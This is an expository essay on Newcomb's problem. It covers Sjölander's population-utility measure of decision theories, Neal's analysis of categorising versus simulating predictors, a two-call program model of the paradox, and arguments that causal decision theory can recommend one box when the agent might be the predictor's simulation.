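Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare one theory the winner in Newcomb's problem without saying what they are measuring. His 2026 paper defines the best theory as the one that would give a population the highest average utility if a policymaker could make everyone follow it, perhaps through education.

To apply it, Sjölander writes each problem as a set of equations in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and random factors. He defines evidential decision theory by conditioning, so an evidential agent picks the act with the highest expected utility among people who do it. He defines causal decision theory by intervening, so a causal agent picks the act that would have the highest expected utility if something outside the model made everyone do it. Unusually, the agent's decision theory is also a variable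 in the model, so he can ask what would happen if somebody changed it.

Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory when agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. This result applies to his version of the smoking lesion. He also proves that a third theory, which he calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as both. It tells agents to maximise their own utility instead of the population's average, which helps when the same act is good for some people and bad for others. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does.

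But Newcomb's problem may break the assumption behind these proofs, because a predictor might respond to the agent's decision theory directly. It could do so by picking up signs such as eye movements or neural activity. Sjölander therefore draws an arrow from the decision theory to the forecast. He writes Δ for the size of this effect, which is how much more often the predictor would forecast two boxes if everyone followed causal decision theory than if everyone followed evidential decision theory. With the usual prizes, the averages differ as follows:

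average under causal theory − average under evidential theory = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ

The population does better with causal decision theory if Δ is below 0.001 and with evidential decision theory if it is above. If the predictor adjusts almost perfectly, with Δ = 0.98, evidential decision theory yields $979,000 more per person. If the predictor looks only at traits such as age, sex and education, which training in decision theory would not change, Δ is zero and causal decision theory yields $1,000 more per person. Between these extremes, a rule that makes people choose partly at random might do better than either theory.

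This result separates two meanings of "a reliable predictor." R measures how well forecasts match choices in the population as it is, and Δ measures how the forecasts would change if people began to decide differently. A predictor who works from age and education could have an accuracy well above 0.5005, enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one box, and still have a Δ of zero. Anyone who then switched to one-boxing would lose $1,000, because the forecast would stay the same.

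A two-boxer can accept all of this without changing their mind. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by what happens when people acquire them before the forecast, and causal theorists already grant that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance. If we intervene on the act but not on the decision theory in the same model, the forecast doesn't change and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, even when Δ is 0.98.

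## How the predictor could be right, and what changes if it simulates you

Sjölander's Δ measures how far forecasts would follow a change in the way people decide, and its size depends on how the predictor works. Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem don't explain how the predictor works. J. L. Mackie concluded in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets all the story's conditions. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who takes the problem seriously to describe a case in full, including why a rational person would trust the predictor's record. Neal takes up that challenge. He thinks that a predictor that sorts people into categories could exist today and be moderately accurate, but that a nearly perfect one would have to simulate them. He would take both boxes if the predictor sorts people and one box if it simulates them.

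### Sorting people into categories

Philosophy graduate students almost certainly differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if they took one box at exactly the same rate as everyone else. But such a broad category will contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers, and a predictor can do better by combining attributes. One of Neal's narrower categories is people who come from North America, have not taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. An attribute can help even if it has little influence on the choice. Height, for instance, is correlated with sex, and men and women may choose differently.

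The obvious rule is to predict that each person will do what most people in their category do. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people are in category A, where 40 would take one box, and the other 200 are in category B, where 110 would. The predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone in A and one box for everyone in B, so it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%).

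Newcomb's problem requires the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so it has to randomise. If it predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of category A, it gets a few more one-boxers right and some two-boxers wrong, which makes its accuracy 77.0% for each group. This is the highest equal accuracy possible with these two categories.

In general, let wᵢ be the share of the population in category i, and qᵢ the share of that category who would take one box. Let pᵢ be the probability with which the predictor forecasts one box for its members. The predictor has accuracy R for one-boxers and two-boxers alike if both of these hold:

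- for one-boxers: R = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ
- for two-boxers: R = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

The maximum R depends on how much the share of people who take one box differs between categories. In one example with three categories, where 80%, 10% and 70% of people take one box, the maximum is 70.7%. If one person in ten belongs to a category where 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both, the maximum is 94.1%. The predictor reaches this by predicting one box for 94.1% of the people in that category, although most of them take both, and two boxes for everyone else.

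The predictor also has to find out how people in each category choose, and their answers to a hypothetical question are unreliable. Neal's predictor therefore deceives a large sample of people into thinking they face a proven predictor, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants, and watches what they take. The advertised accuracy may affect how people choose, so if the results don't support that figure, the predictor tries a lower one on new people and repeats this until the advertised and achievable accuracy match. Neal concedes that there may be no match above 0.5005, though he thinks this is unlikely.

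With 20 attributes there would be more than a million categories, too many to count the people in each. A statistical model that considers attributes only in pairs would need 231 numbers, but would lose some accuracy.

Neal calls it "pretty much certain" that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements would give an accuracy substantially above 0.5005. He doesn't estimate how far above, and the 70% and 80% in his examples are illustrations. The closest thing to data comes from Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Their prediction program was fictitious, but they later found that a simple rule based on participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

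### Whether the record applies to the agent

Evidential decision theory uses the agent's own probabilities, so a predictor's good record across the population isn't enough to justify taking one box. Viger, Hefer and Viger published a story in 2019 about a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, which she is. The student takes both boxes, to her classmates' approval, and gets $1,000. The story seems to mock two-boxers, but Neal argues that she chose correctly, because she knew that philosophy students usually take both boxes and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on. She could therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty and that taking it alone would get her nothing.

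The problem therefore doesn't work for an agent who knows their category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, because their choice gives them no further evidence about the contents. If the categories depend on something like gene variants, the agent may not know which one they belong to, and then R applies to them exactly.

Neal also calculates the intermediate case, in which agents know their category but not how its members choose. Suppose one category holds 80% of people and the other 20%, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and the agent starts with no view about either category. Someone in the larger category should put the chance of a correct prediction at about 72%, and someone in the smaller one at about 63%. The estimates differ because the predictor can be right 70% of the time overall while doing worse with the smaller category.

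Private knowledge is a harder problem. An agent might think of what seems a brilliant new argument for taking both boxes and doubt that a predictor who knows only their age and schooling could have foreseen it. In one of Neal's calculations, the agent knows they have a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share. The probability they assign to the forecast being correct drops from 70% to about 56%, but evidential decision theory still recommends one box. Real people know many such things about themselves. The predictor can keep its categories secret or make them narrow, but Neal doesn't claim that this would always work. He only needs us to be able to imagine the case without demons or future technology.

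### One forecast for everybody

Neal then simplifies the problem by having the predictor make the same forecast for everyone. In this "impersonal" variant, the predictor estimates whether most people in a population would take one box or both. It fills every opaque box if the majority would take one and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants know the size of the majority, R, but not which choice it makes.

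Consider an agent who thinks either majority equally likely and regards themselves as typical. If most people take one box, the agent has probability R of doing so too, and otherwise the probability is 1 − R. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(full | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

By the same calculation, the box is empty with probability R if the agent takes both boxes. These are the same probabilities as in the standard problem, so evidential decision theory again recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

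To see what happens to the money, take two towns of 100 people with R = 0.8:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Town where most take one box | 80 people get $1,000,000 each | 20 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Town where most take both | 20 people get $0 each | 80 people get $1,000 each |
| Average over both towns | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Within each town, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better on average only because most of them live in the town with the full boxes. Neal concludes that one-boxers in this variant can't cite their wealth as evidence that they chose well.

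This weakens the argument from average returns that Ahmed and Price gave for one-boxing. One-boxers here average almost $600,000 more than two-boxers, but nobody moves to the other town by switching from two boxes to one. An evidential theorist can still say that the agent doesn't know which town they are in, and that taking one box is evidence of being in the better one. But the theorist then has to accept that everyone who takes one box for this reason ends up $1,000 poorer than if they had taken both.

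### Why Neal takes both boxes from this predictor

The impersonal variant is one step in a longer argument that starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. The tickle defence lets evidential theorists agree, because a craving already reveals the lesion. In Neal's version, everyone likes smoking equally and has the same beliefs about it, but the lesion affects which decision theory people find convincing. People with the lesion tend to reason causally and smoke, while those without it tend to reason evidentially and refrain. No craving reveals the lesion in advance, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend refraining. Neal thinks the agent should still smoke, because a lesion does the same harm however it influences behaviour.

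Eells had ruled out such cases by arguing that rational people would all use the same decision rule. Neal replies that this assumes nobody makes mistakes about decision theory. He says the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows otherwise, since many careful people must be wrong about it whichever side is right.

Category prediction has the same causal structure but far more possible causes. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have read *Peer Gynt*, and the Italians are mostly Catholic and have read *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor is right 80% of the time and may be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. An agent who reaches for both boxes expects one to be empty but doesn't know why. Neal argues that an agent who knew exactly what linked their choice to the forecast would see that they should take both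 boxes. Since this is true for every possible link, the agent should also take both boxes without knowing which link is the real one.

John Pollock made a similar argument using a case where a gene predicts the choice. Suppose a test would tell the agent which variant of the gene they have, and therefore whether the box is full. The agent would take both boxes whatever the result, so they may as well take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. The agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box only until they learn the result, so a rational agent can choose differently before and after the test.

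Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that an agent who follows the evidential formula should refuse the test even if it is free. If half the population has each variant, taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000 on average. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the formula gives taking one box untested an expected value of $990,000. Neal's argument will persuade people who find refusing the test absurd, or who would smoke even when no craving reveals the lesion. Someone who accepts refusing the test and not smoking can still take one box, and Neal admits that he is relying on intuitive judgements.

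### What a simulation would need

Sorting works by comparing an agent with similar people, and the more detail it uses, the fewer similar people there are. Nobody else has the same pattern of connections between brain cells, so a predictor can't look up how often people with that pattern take one box. To use such detail, it has to know how the brain produces decisions. Neal also points out that a choice may depend on whether a memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. He concludes that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% requires the predictor to simulate the agent's deliberation.

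The predictor would have to do the following:

1. Measure the agent's brain and body in great detail without noticeably changing them.
2. Record everything in the deliberation room, which must be sealed off from the outside world, because a noise or a draught could change the agent's thoughts.
3. Run a model of the agent thinking in that room, faster than the agent will think.
4. Read off the model's choice and fill the box before the agent goes in.

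If the computer is too slow, the predictor could delay the agent. Neal suggests using strong gravity to slow time for the agent, though he calls this utterly impractical.

The idea is much older than Neal's paper. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) regarded simulation as the best kind of predictive process. Someone could predict his choice by building a replica of him, placing it in "a replica of my predicament" and watching whether it took the thousand dollars. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It need not be very reliable, because evidential and causal decision theory disagree once its average reliability exceeds 0.5005.

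Lewis thought the most readily available replica was another person in the same position. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people separately choose whether to give up a little to help each other, and each can treat the other's choice as a forecast of their own. Neal objects that such a forecast isn't about anyone in particular, since one embezzler's choice predicts an accomplice's no better than that of any other embezzler of the same type. He therefore classes the prisoner's dilemma with his impersonal variant. A simulation built from a scan of one person's brain avoids this objection.

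### Quantum states, sensitive minds and coin tosses

In classical physics, the predictor could measure every particle as precisely as it liked without disturbing any, then calculate what they would do. Quantum mechanics rules this out. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* reports a talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the theorem to argue that the brain scan needed for a predictor's computer model can't be perfectly faithful.

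How much this matters depends on how fine the relevant detail is. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, pointed out that quantum randomness alone doesn't remove the paradox. A predictor who knew the quantum state of the agent's brain could calculate the probability of each choice, which would be enough. The difficulty is learning that state. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explored the possibility that people have "Knightian freedom", meaning that nobody could even assign reliable probabilities to what they will do.

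Thinking may depend only on coarser features, such as the strength of connections between cells, which a predictor could measure well enough, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a simulation could in principle produce a conscious being very like the agent, but that some people's decisions depend so delicately on a memory or on the timing of a reaction that the simulation would often choose differently. Although the no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copy of a person, it doesn't rule out one that chooses the same way 99% of the time, which is far more accuracy than Newcomb's problem needs.

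An agent can also make prediction harder on purpose. Suppose half the participants use a random device that picks one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use a device that does so with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart will be right 80% of the time by predicting each group's more likely choice. But an agent who has settled on the 0.8 device can infer that their opaque box is full. The device's choice then gives no evidence about the contents, so the two theories no longer conflict.

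Nozick avoided this by leaving the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal thinks this is as arbitrary as leaving it empty for anyone who uses logarithms while thinking. According to Neal, Aaronson proposed instead that the probability of the predictor filling the box should equal the agent's probability of taking one box. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking one box with probability 1, and causal decision theory with probability 0, so the two theories still conflict.

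Some ways of randomising would not fool a simulation. An agent might decide to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They don't know the sum until they work it out, but an accurate simulation of them would get the same result.

### Why a program can be copied exactly

The physical obstacles don't apply to an agent that is a program on a digital computer. Its complete state is a finite string of zeros and ones, which a computer can read without changing. Engineers design the hardware so that small physical disturbances don't turn a 0 into a 1. As Neal notes, a predictor could copy such an agent, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and see what it chooses before the original begins. If the program uses an ordinary random-number routine, the copy will produce the same "random" numbers, because the predictor copied the routine's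 state too. The copy and the original can differ only if a machine makes an error or something from outside, such as live video, reaches one and not the other.

*Scott Aaronson on free will* reports that Aaronson considers this a crucial difference between a person and a digital upload, but finds his arguments unconvincing. Neal sets the digital case aside because Newcomb's problem is about how humans should decide, and he is unsure whether the right choice would be the same for a program. Still, the digital case shows most clearly how exact simulation affects the two original arguments, because the whole problem can be written in a few lines.

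### A world that calls the agent twice

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* treats the world as a program and the agent as a smaller program inside it. Let A() be the agent's decision function, which returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. To "call" a function is to run it and use its answer. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

```
def world():
    forecast = A()
    if forecast == 1:
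        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor makes the first call to decide whether to fill the box. The second call is the agent's actual choice, and world() returns the payoff.

One-boxers work out what each answer is worth by substituting it wherever A() appears. If A() is 1, the forecast is 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000, the choice is 1, and world() returns $1,000,000. If A() is 2, the opaque box is empty, the agent takes both boxes, and world() returns $1,000.

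The two-boxer substitutes the choice only in the second call. By then the first call has finished and the variable "opaque" has some value c. A choice of 1 returns c and a choice of 2 returns c + 1,000, so 2 is better by $1,000 whether c is zero or a million. This is the dominance argument, and its arithmetic is also correct.

The two calculations disagree about which combinations of forecast and choice to consider:

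| First call | Second call | Payoff | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | $1,001,000 | No |
| 2 | 1 | $0 | No |
| 2 | 2 | $1,000 | Yes |

A() runs the same instructions on the same input both times, so it returns the same answer. No way of writing A() produces either of the middle rows, which are the top-right and bottom-left cells of the original payoff table. These outcomes were rare with a 99% accurate predictor and are impossible with an exact simulation. Each of the dominance argument's two comparisons includes one of them.

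This depends on the two calls being exactly alike. If A() could count how many times it had run, it could return 1 the first time and 2 the second, and collect $1,001,000. But then the first call would not be an exact simulation of the second, because the counter would have a different value.

Real randomness also makes the missing rows possible again, because separate calls to A() can return different values. Suppose A() returns 1 with probability p, independently in each call. The average payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1, so the best program still always takes one box.

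An agent can earn more by randomising if the predictor runs several simulations and goes by the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations. An agent that takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times will occasionally pick up the extra $1,000, while two of the three simulations will almost never both take two boxes. The best such policy earns an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal takes this to refute the idea that an agent and its simulations must be treated as a single person who always makes the same choice.

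### Assumptions that exact simulation strains

Savage's formula requires states that are independent of the agent's acts. In world(), the usual states, box full and box empty, don't have even the weakest kind of independence, logical independence, because the box is never full when the agent takes both. Relabelling the states as "right" and "wrong" doesn't restore the missing combinations. The predictor is never wrong, so only the "right" column is left, where one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The box's contents are still causally independent of the final choice, which is enough for causal decision theory.

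Standard theories also assume that an act happens once, in one place. Here the output of A() appears first in the predictor's computer and then in the agent's. In Pearl's method, we set the act and trace its effects, but the method doesn't specify which of the two outputs counts as the act. Setting only the later output gives the dominance argument, while setting both gives a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Functional decision theory sets both, because it treats the agent as choosing the function's output.

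The remaining assumption is that a rational agent already knows every logical truth. The ordinary rules of probability give all such truths a probability of 1. What A() returns follows from its code, so an ideal reasoner who knew the code would be certain of its own choice before deliberating. If it were certain of returning 2, P(one box) would be 0, and Jeffrey's formula would have to divide by zero to find P(full | one box). Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case from their claim that evidential decision theory takes one box.

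A less than ideal reasoner can avoid the difficulty by not yet knowing what it will do. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* can read its own code and the code of world(). It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that if it returns a certain answer, then world() returns a certain amount, and it chooses the answer with the highest amount. It couldn't just run world(), because world() would call the agent, which would run world() again, without end.

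*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related problem for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Bayesian reasoning usually starts with many complete descriptions of how the world might be and eliminates those that don't fit the evidence. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store even one complete and accurate description. It also can't try different inputs from outside the world to see what happens, which makes it hard to define what "choosing" means.

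### The causalist's reply

A causal theorist can accept the whole table and still take both boxes. The first call finishes before the second begins, and nothing in the second can change the variable "opaque". The calls agree because the same code produces both, which makes the code a common cause, like the lesion that leads to both smoking and cancer.

A causal theorist asked to write A() before the program started would make it return 1, because the code would affect both calls. The agent in the second call cannot affect the first. Lewis, who wrote about replicas with simulation explicitly in mind, would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

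On this view, an unreachable cell shows only that two things always go together. Suppose that everyone with the smoking lesion smoked and nobody else did. Two cells of that table would be empty too, but refraining from smoking would still not remove a lesion. The causal theorist therefore thinks it makes sense to ask what the agent would have got by taking both boxes when the first call returned 1, even though A() never does this. We often ask what would have happened if a machine had done something its design rules out.

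One-boxers answer that the two kinds of empty cell differ. The lesion and the smoking are separate facts that happen to coincide, so a drug or an act of will might produce one without the other. But a function can't give two answers to the same input, so an agent who imagines choosing 2 after a forecast of 1 is imagining that A() is a different function. The main question for functional decision theory is whether this difference should matter in a theory of choice. An agent can also one-box while accepting everything the causalist says about causes, because it may be unable to tell whether it is the agent choosing a box or the simulation whose choice determines what the predictor puts in one.

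## Whether causal decision theory can itself recommend one box

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the choice comes too late to affect what is in them. But if the predictor works by simulation, an earlier choice does affect the contents. The simulated agent thinks about the problem and chooses one box or both, and the predictor fills the opaque box accordingly. If the simulation is faithful, everything seems the same to the simulated agent as to the real one, so someone deliberating about the boxes can't tell which of the two they are. If they are the simulated agent, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box for the real agent.

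The argument requires no change to causal decision theory. Lewis's version averages over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's act, and "I am the simulation" is one more such hypothesis. If it is true, the contents of the box depend on the act in the ordinary causal sense.

### How the argument developed

Aaronson published the argument on his blog in 2005, believing it was new. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A person could base the choice of boxes on anything. In his example, someone remembers being told off at summer camp, counts the letters in three names from the memory, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that can foresee that choice must be able to foresee everything else about the person. Aaronson called such a task "you-complete", adapting a term from the theory of computation. By his definition, the predictor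 is therefore running another copy of you. Pinching yourself doesn't prove that you are the real one, because the copy does the same.

A reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast the choice of boxes, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the choice might depend on any memory, so anyone who can forecast it can forecast the rest. This is convincing for a predictor who never fails, even with people who choose by counting the letters in a remembered name, but much less so for a moderately good one. When Aaronson repeated the argument in a university lecture, *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, he mentioned a simple program of his that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right about 70% of the time, though it was not a copy of the person typing.

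In a 2013 essay, Aaronson called this the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him. He wrote that if you are the simulation, your decision can affect what the predictor does "in an ordinary, causal way". He also made the argument in his book of the same year, *Quantum Computing since Democritus*.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalled that he had written a paper on this idea twenty years earlier and that the philosophy journal *Mind* had rejected it. His version rests only on his view that such an accurate predictor would have to simulate the brain in detail, not on a special definition of "you". Functionalism holds that a system is conscious because of how its states work together, not because of what it is made of, so on that view the simulation is a conscious being.

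The 2006 paper also reconsiders the friend who can see into the opaque box. Neal thought that the friend might not be there, since the agent might be in a simulation that doesn't include the friend, and that a friend who was there and understood the situation would recommend one box. The last claim needs a qualification, because a friend who somehow knew that they were both real would still recommend two. If the friend were inside the simulation, they would be as unsure as the agent whether the scene was real, and would have good reason to recommend one box.

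### Neal's table and the causal calculation

Neal works the argument out in detail in his 2026 paper. The agent knows that the predictor simulates participants and is right nearly every time. They think they are as likely to be the simulation as the real participant, and in either case they want the real participant to get the money. There are four states, depending on which of the two the agent is and on what the other one chooses. Each cell shows what the real participant receives:

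| | Agent is real; simulation takes one | Agent is real; simulation takes both | Agent is simulated; real one takes one | Agent is simulated; real one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the agent is real, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If the agent is simulated, taking one box is better by $1,000,000 whatever the real participant goes on to do. Neither option is better in all four columns, so dominance no longer settles the matter and the agent has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. The gain depends only on whether the agent is real or simulated:

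U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

Causal decision theory therefore recommends one box. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation, because the theory counts only what this agent's own choice causes.

Neal also shows that dominance comes back if we average over the two things the agent might be. The columns are then the possible choices of the other one:

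| | The other takes one box | The other takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| Take both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is now better by $499,500 in both columns, so the principle that two-boxers rely on favours one box.

Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing leads by $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the causal figure of $499,500, because the evidential calculation also counts the likelihood that the other party, whether agent or simulation, has taken one box too. Neal adds the causal gains from both choices and gets the same total, 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

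Since both theories now recommend one box, we can't use the simulation case to decide which of them is right. Many people feel sure that they should take one box from a predictor who is almost never wrong, and evidential theorists count that feeling in their favour. Neal concludes that a causal theorist can share the feeling if only simulation can produce such a predictor.

One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because in Newcomb's problem the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that the conditions can be read this way, but he says that anyone who insists on that reading should conclude that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

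### How small the probability can be

The agent doesn't have to think that being simulated is as likely as not. Let s be the probability they give to being the simulation. One-boxing has the higher causal expected utility when

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) > 0

which simplifies to 1,001,000s > 1,000, or s > 1/1001. That is just under one in a thousand:

| Probability of being the simulation | Gain from taking one box |
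|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 |
| 0.1 | $99,100 |
| 0.01 | $9,010 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

This threshold, like the evidential one of 0.5005, depends on the ratio of the prizes. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the agent would need a probability above 1/11.

This also shows that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes only if the agent is nearly certain that one of Neal's assumptions fails.

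### Whether the simulation is conscious

If a simulation has no experiences, an agent who is having experiences knows they are not a simulation. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a person but isn't conscious. An agent who is sure that the predictor simulates people only as zombies should set s at zero, and causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks we should treat a forecast made by simulating a zombie like one made by sorting people into categories, but he doesn't argue for this.

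*Outside the Box*, an article from FQXi, which funds research on the foundations of physics, describes another way for this assumption to fail. In some quantum set-ups, one can infer the result of a computation without running it, much as one can test whether a bomb works without setting it off in a related thought experiment. A predictor might then learn what a simulation of the agent would choose without creating a second consciousness. An agent who knew that the predictor worked this way would have no reason to suspect that they were simulated, and would take both boxes on causal grounds, however accurate the predictor was.

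But few people are certain whether such a simulation would be conscious. Suppose an agent gives probability f to the simulation being conscious, and thinks that if it is, they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Then s = f/2, which exceeds the threshold when f is above about 0.002. A causal theorist who thinks functionalism is probably false, but gives it a 1% chance, should still take one box.

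### Whether it cares about the real agent's money

The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the simulated agent chooses, so that agent never spends any money. If they care only about what happens to them, they gain nothing from causing the box to be filled. An agent with these preferences should choose as if they were real, since their choice makes no difference to them if they are simulated. Causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking one, as in the original problem.

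Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation thinks almost exactly as the real participant does and never knows it isn't the real one. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. An agent changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about people very like them would have no reason to care about their own future, and every decision is about the future. In 2006 he suggested that the agent might have meant to give the money to charity, in which case it doesn't matter whether the real agent or the simulation is choosing. Aaronson, replying to a reader, stipulated that the simulated agent's goal is still to maximise the real one's earnings.

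Under the standard conditions, the agent cares only about the money in this one episode. This doesn't settle whether the simulation regards the real participant's money as its own, but even slight concern for the real participant is enough to favor one-boxing. If s is one half and the simulation values each of the real participant's dollars at a fraction c of what the real participant does, one-boxing is the better choice when c is greater than 0.001.

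### Whether the agent has any sign of which it is

An agent who could tell whether they were simulated would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, so the real participant would collect $1,001,000. A predictor who wants accurate forecasts must therefore ensure that nothing in the simulation reveals that it is a simulation.

A reader of *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, the blog post announcing Aaronson's lecture, asked what the simulated agent finds when it opens the box. Another reader replied that by then the predictor has what it needs and can stop the simulation. If so, opening the box would reveal whether the agent is real or simulated, but only after the agent has chosen.

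The simulation might still be imperfect in ways that the agent notices. If the agent started from even odds, causal decision theory would recommend both boxes only after the agent saw evidence about a thousand times more likely to appear in the real room than in the simulated one. A feeling that everything looks real wouldn't be enough, since a faithful simulation would produce the same feeling.

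### Sleeping Beauty and the probability of being simulated

Neal assumes that an agent who is simulated once should assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. That seems natural when the predictor always simulates the agent exactly once. If the predictor simulates only some people, it is less clear what the agent should believe, and philosophers have argued about the same difficulty in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

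Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. They then put her back to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" say ½, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say ⅓, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

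*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this to a predictor who is right 75% of the time. In its model, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. There is one agent after heads and two after tails, just as Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer gives tails a probability of ½ and splits it equally between the two agents, so the chance of being the simulation is ¼. A thirder gives tails ⅔, so the chance is ⅓. Both are far above 1/1001, so causal decision theory recommends one box either way.

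With smaller prizes the two rules can disagree. Suppose that the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing, with $1,000 in the transparent box as before. Someone who could commit themselves in advance would choose one-boxing, which averages 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875, over two-boxing, which averages 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. The causal gain from taking one box is:

- for a halfer: ¼ × 2,500 − ¾ × 1,000 = −$125
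- for a thirder: ⅓ × 2,500 − ⅔ × 1,000 = about $167

The halfer takes both boxes and does worse on average than the thirder. The thirder's figure of $166.67 also matches the advantage of committing in advance. On average, 1.5 agents face the choice, and 1.5 × $166.67 = $250, the difference between $1,875 and $1,625.

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. When everything that depends on the agent's choice does so through exact copies of the agent, a causal decision theorist who follows a general form of thirding could always adopt the policy that is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends when the world contains no exact copies. They describe each case with a function F, where F(p) is the probability that some other part of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, acts a certain way if the agent acts that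 way with probability p.

In one of their examples, Dorothea has an identical twin, Theodora, who is less decisive than she is. Both must choose whether to testify against the other. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise. Theodora chooses twice, so she runs six simulations in all. Dorothea should therefore think she has a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea and a 6/7 chance of being one of the simulations.

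Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this sort exists only for certain polynomials. If F is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as we like. If F is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign suitable probabilities without a simulation model. But if F has jumps, in some cases no reasonable rule for self-locating belief lets causal decision theory match the best policy. Their methods don't cover Nozick's stipulation that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which has a jump of this kind. The box is full for an agent who is certain to take only that box, but empty for one who does so with probability 0.9999.

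These results show that a causal theorist can often find beliefs that support the best policy, but not that the agent should hold those beliefs. When the predictor runs a conscious simulation, the agent has an ordinary reason to suspect that they are the simulation. But Theodora runs no simulation, so Dorothea would have to believe that she is probably part of Theodora's thinking. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that acts exactly as they do, whether or not it simulates them. A two-boxer can reply that anyone who is conscious and deliberating already knows they are not a mere forecast.

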